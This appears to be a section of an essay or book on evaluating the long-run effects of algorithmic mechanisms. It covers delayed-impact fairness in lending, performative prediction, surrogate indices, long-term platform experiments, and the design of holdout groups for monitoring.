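In the simulation, repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting takes away 150. If p is the chance that she repays, the expected change is

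75p − 150(1 − p)

which is positive only if p is above two-thirds. The bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it makes a profit only if p is above 80%. A bank that simply maximises profit therefore turns away some people whom a loan would help, but it doesn't lend to anyone whose score it should expect to fall.

Suppose 100 people in a disadvantaged group apply for loans.

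| Chance of repaying | Applicants | Expected change in score per loan |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | +52.5 |
| 70% | 20 | +7.5 |
| 50% | 60 | −37.5 |

The profit-maximising bank lends only to the first 20, which raises the disadvantaged group's average score by 10.5 points. Lending to the first 40 would raise it by 12. A fairness rule might require the bank to lend to the same share of applicants in every group. If the bank chooses 80% because that suits a larger and richer group, it also lends to 40 of the people who are as likely to default as to repay, and the disadvantaged group's average score falls by 3 points.

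Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied their model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Equal lending rates lowered the expected average score of Black borrowers. A fairness rule requiring equal lending rates only among people who would repay had about the same effect on Black borrowers' scores as profit maximisation. When the researchers assumed that the bank lost ten times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, the bank lent more cautiously and equal lending rates no longer lowered the average.

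The result depends on assumptions that a regulator would need to check. Liu and colleagues chose the figures of 75 and 150, and in their model, being refused a loan doesn't change anyone's score. They also show that equal lending rates cause harm less often if the bank underestimates how likely the disadvantaged group is to repay. A credit score is also only a proxy for welfare, since a loan that pays for a car or a course may be worth more to the borrower than the points she risks losing.

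Liu and colleagues suggest that instead of following fairness rules, the bank could choose loans to raise borrowers' scores directly, if it could predict how each loan would affect the borrower. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) describes a method that learns these effects from records of what happened after past decisions, so the designer does not have to know them in advance.

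### When a rule changes its own evidence

A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that prompts drastic public health measures and later looks wrong because the measures worked. Learned mechanisms raise the same problem when their operators judge them by data from people already living under them, because the new rule produces the data that seem to confirm it. This differs from the Lucas critique, which concerns data from old rules.

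Suppose a bank charges more interest to borrowers it considers likely to default, and the higher payments cause some of them to default. If the bank forecasts a default rate of p for a group, the actual rate is 10% plus half of p. The last column of the table shows the forecasts' error, counting each default as 1 and each repayment as 0.

| Forecast | Actual default rate | Average squared error |
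|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 0.22 |
| 30% | 25% | 0.19 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |

A bank forecasts that 40% of its borrowers will default, but only 30% do, so it lowers the forecast to 30%. Then 25% default, and the bank keeps lowering its forecast until it settles at 20%. *Performative Prediction* (2020), which introduced this framework, calls such a forecast stable because retraining on the data it produces would not change it. An auditor who compared the stable forecast with outcomes would find it perfectly accurate.

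But twice as many people default under the stable forecast as would if the bank charged everyone the lowest rate. The lowest forecast also has the smallest average error, which makes it "performatively optimal". The bank cannot learn this from its own records, because nobody in them received the lowest rate. To find out, it would have to offer that rate to some borrowers, ideally chosen at random.

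The gap between stable and optimal rules can be arbitrarily large, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case where methods for finding a stable rule lead to the worst rule available. Developers still often aim for stability because they can reach it by retraining, according to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026). Even a rule that is optimal in this sense only minimises prediction error. A lender whose interest rates drove almost everybody into default could forecast defaults very accurately, so evaluators need a separate measure of how borrowers fare.

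A recent field experiment shows how retraining can work against a measure meant to protect users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a short-video platform's attempt to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform showed randomly chosen users more short videos of celebrities telling them to go to bed. During the campaign week, these users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18%. Their use stayed higher for several weeks after the reminders stopped.

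Luo and colleagues attribute this to what the recommender learned from the campaign. It had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they wanted, so it had little data on how much they liked them. The campaign supplied that data, and the system then recommended more of them. The researchers see this as a better match between users and videos, and it may be one by the standard of revealed preference. But the change defeated the purpose of the campaign, and a test that ended with the last reminder would have missed the lasting effect.

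The effects of other temporary changes do fade. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports that the effects of personalised podcast recommendations on Spotify shrank quickly when the experiment ended, and some disappeared. However, Spotify also briefly removed the shelf that displayed the podcasts, so people had fewer chances to continue the habit.

### Forecasting the long run

Few evaluators can wait years for results. A surrogate is a short-run measurement used to predict a long-run outcome, and Susan Athey and colleagues proposed combining several of them into a surrogate index. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) gives the formula, which in simplified form is

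index(s, x) = average of Y among people with short-run results s and background x

where Y is the long-run outcome. Evaluators estimate and use the index in three steps:

1. They take historical data that include both short-run results and the long-run outcome, and fit a model that predicts the second from the first.
2. They run a short randomised experiment and measure the same short-run results.
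3. They calculate the index for each participant. The average under the new rules minus the average under the old ones is the forecast effect.

Suppose that in the historical data, long-run satisfaction equals a constant plus 0.5 times reported usefulness minus 0.3 times hours of use. A new mechanism raises reported usefulness by 0.2 and hours of use by 0.4.

| Short-run result | Change | Weight | Effect on the forecast |
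|---|---|---|---|
| Reported usefulness | +0.2 | 0.5 | +0.10 |
| Hours of use | +0.4 | −0.3 | −0.12 |
| Total | | | −0.02 |

The forecast is a small loss, although a score based on engagement would call the mechanism a success because people use it more.

The key assumption, called surrogacy, is that the mechanism affects the long-run outcome only through the short-run results in the index. Suppose this mechanism also weakens people's friendships, which lowers their satisfaction by a further 0.1 without changing how useful they find it or how long they use it. The true loss is then 0.12, six times the forecast. More historical data would not correct the error, because the index does not measure friendship.

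The weights must also reflect causal effects. Lonely people may use the service more and be less satisfied for reasons unrelated to it, which would make hours of use look more harmful than they are. If an extra hour really lowers satisfaction by only 0.1, the first two effects add up to a gain of 0.06 instead of a loss of 0.02. The relationship in the historical data must also still hold for the people in the experiment, an assumption called comparability.

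Surrogate indices have done well in some tests. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), an index's estimates after the first month were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Targeting people based on revenue in the first few months did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice. But revenue is easier to record than welfare, and a company can eventually check its forecasts against its accounts.

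*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of industry practice, drawing on 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts often found it hard to beat a very simple surrogate, the short-run effect on the outcome of interest. They preferred to learn surrogates from past experiments rather than from ordinary usage data, because heavy users of a service differ from other users in many ways. In a 21-month study of advertising on the Pandora music service, methods based on ordinary data often gave biased estimates of long-run effects, and sometimes got the direction wrong.

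Sigerson and colleagues also warn that an index can give misleadingly narrow confidence intervals, because the intervals don't account for the possibility that the index's assumptions are false. In the example, an evaluator might report a loss between 0.01 and 0.03 when the true loss is 0.12.

Training a mechanism to maximise the index also risks making the index less informative. One participant described a team that finds a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60, then sends people a notification every seven days. The notification raises activity on day 7, but that activity no longer predicts activity on day 60, as Goodhart's law would suggest.

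### Experiments that changed their answer

Google's work on search advertising is an early example of longer testing. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes studies of whether people who see many poor advertisements learn to ignore them. The studies usually lasted about three months, during which one group saw more advertisements than the other. Afterwards, both groups saw the same advertisements for a time, so if the group that had seen more now clicked less, the difference had to come from what people had learned.

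Showing more advertisements could raise revenue in a short test, but if the advertisements were poor, it also made people less willing to click later. Google cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues, who worked there, report that both users and the business benefited. Evaluators could use the same method to check whether a mechanism has lasting effects on people, by putting everyone under the same rules after a trial and continuing to survey them.

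Facebook ran a year-long test in which some users received only a few notifications. These users were more satisfied but at first used Facebook less, according to a post by the company's analysts quoted in exde601e's *Analytics at Meta* (2023). Their use slowly recovered, and after a year they used Facebook more than people who received the usual number. Sigerson and colleagues list several other experiments in which the result changed over time.

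| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook ranked posts with fewer penalties for low quality, such as clickbait | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after one month | Activity lower after two years |
| YouTube moved "trashy" and tabloid-style videos down | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher after three months |
| Pinterest tested badges | Daily users up 7% | Daily users up 2.5% |

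A company that judged the first two changes by their early results would have made the wrong choices, even by its own measure. On the same basis, Pinterest would have kept its badges but expected too much from them.

Reversals seem to be uncommon. The experts at the workshop considered them rare outside a few areas, including content quality, pricing and aggressive charging in games. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months 95% of the time. But two months may be too short for people to change their habits. Companies also usually stop tests that start badly, so they seldom learn whether an early loss would have become a gain. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce.

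More often, the size of an effect changes over time. On social media, the effect of a new ranking on daily use takes about a month to reach half its final size. If it approaches that size exponentially, a one-week test captures only about 15% of the long-run effect, and a two-week test about 28%. A small effect on welfare that grew at the same rate would be very hard to detect in tests this short.

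Almost all of these experiments measured use or revenue, not welfare. A higher click rate can also be misleading. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) reports that Instagram sent significantly fewer notifications a day while the share that users clicked on rose. If a user clicks on 10 of 100 notifications before such a change and 8 of 50 after it, her click rate rises from 10% to 16% even though she clicks less often. She may well prefer getting fewer notifications, but only a survey or a choice between the two versions could show that.

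### A monitoring plan

Monitoring begins with a holdout, a randomly chosen group that stays on the old rules after everyone else has moved to the new ones. This group can be small. If the evaluators survey far more people under the new rules, they need only about half as many answers from the holdout as from each arm of an evenly split trial. To detect a difference of 0.1 points in life satisfaction, they need about 3,100 answers from the holdout. At a 30% response rate, that requires about 10,500 members, roughly 1% of a service with a million users.

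The evaluators should survey both groups before the change and at intervals afterward, for example at one, three, six and twelve months and then yearly. Usage data cannot replace these surveys. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that changes in ranking seldom affect satisfaction or wellbeing enough for a typical experiment to detect. Those experiments run for a week or two, so finding no effect is weak evidence about what happens after a year.

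The comparison has to include people who stop using the service. Sigerson and colleagues point out that short experiments contain too many frequent users and can miss infrequent ones entirely. Evaluators should therefore sample from everyone the service affects and ask for contact details that work outside it. They should also ask people why they left, because someone may abandon a job-matching site in frustration or because she has found a job.

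*Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) describes an experiment on the job-matching platform Wantedly Visit, which ran from 10 November to 8 December 2025. It compared a ranking designed to keep people from leaving the platform with one that maximised the number of matches. The researchers also checked whether companies left, in case the gain to job seekers came at the companies' expense. They assigned recruiters, not job seekers, to the two rankings, so one job seeker could encounter both, which would make the difference between the rankings harder to detect. Four weeks is also a short time to judge whether people stay.

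The operator should decide in advance what results would make it withdraw the mechanism. Otherwise, it can explain away each bad result. Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If the operator checks four times, at a 1.25% significance level each time, the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. When returning to the old rules is easy and continuing could do serious harm, it makes sense to set a stricter rule for declaring success than for stopping. Separate limits for each affected group would prevent a gain for most people from hiding a large loss for a few.

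Retraining makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose the first version of a mechanism raises satisfaction by 0.2 points compared with the old rules, and a retrained version raises it by 0.15. Comparison with the holdout still shows a gain, although the retraining made people worse off. To detect this, the operator could keep a second group on the previous version for a few months after each major update. Detecting a difference of 0.05 points takes about 12,500 answers, four times as many as detecting a difference of 0.1.

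Each update is also a reason to recheck the surrogate index. Sigerson and colleagues warn that an index learned from one kind of change may mislead when applied to another, and can become outdated. In the earlier example, a holdout survey after a year should show a loss near 0.12 instead of the forecast 0.02. The evaluators would then know that the index was missing something, and could ask people about other parts of their lives to find out what.

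### Keeping people on the old rules

If a new mechanism is better, keeping some people on the old one seems unfair to them. They lose a benefit so that others can learn from the comparison, and they may not have agreed to take part. The objection is stronger when the mechanism allocates medical care than when it ranks videos.

Often, however, nobody knows at the start which rules are better. After a month, the people who kept Facebook's usual quality penalties might have seemed worse off, but the later fall in activity suggests that they had the better feed. When a mechanism divides something scarce, such as donated livers, some of the patients who stay under the old rules do better than they would under the new ones.

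A staged rollout gives a comparison without permanently excluding anyone. Suppose a health service plans to introduce a mechanism in 12 regions but can train the staff of only three regions each quarter. The last three regions will wait nine months whatever the order, so the service can draw lots to decide it. During those nine months, it can compare regions under the new rules with regions still under the old ones. Afterwards, it can only compare regions by how long they have had the new rules. A harm that takes a year to appear, like the rise in German petrol margins, would show up in the first regions nine months before it did in the last.

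If good evidence already shows that the old rules do serious harm, the need for a comparison does not justify keeping them. A hospital that knows its health-cost score misses sick Black patients should replace it everywhere, and could still randomly assign clinics to one of two replacement scores. In other cases, the operator can limit the burden on the holdout group by setting an end date and letting people with urgent needs leave early. The evaluators should still count those people in their original group, because removing them would make the old rules look better than they were.
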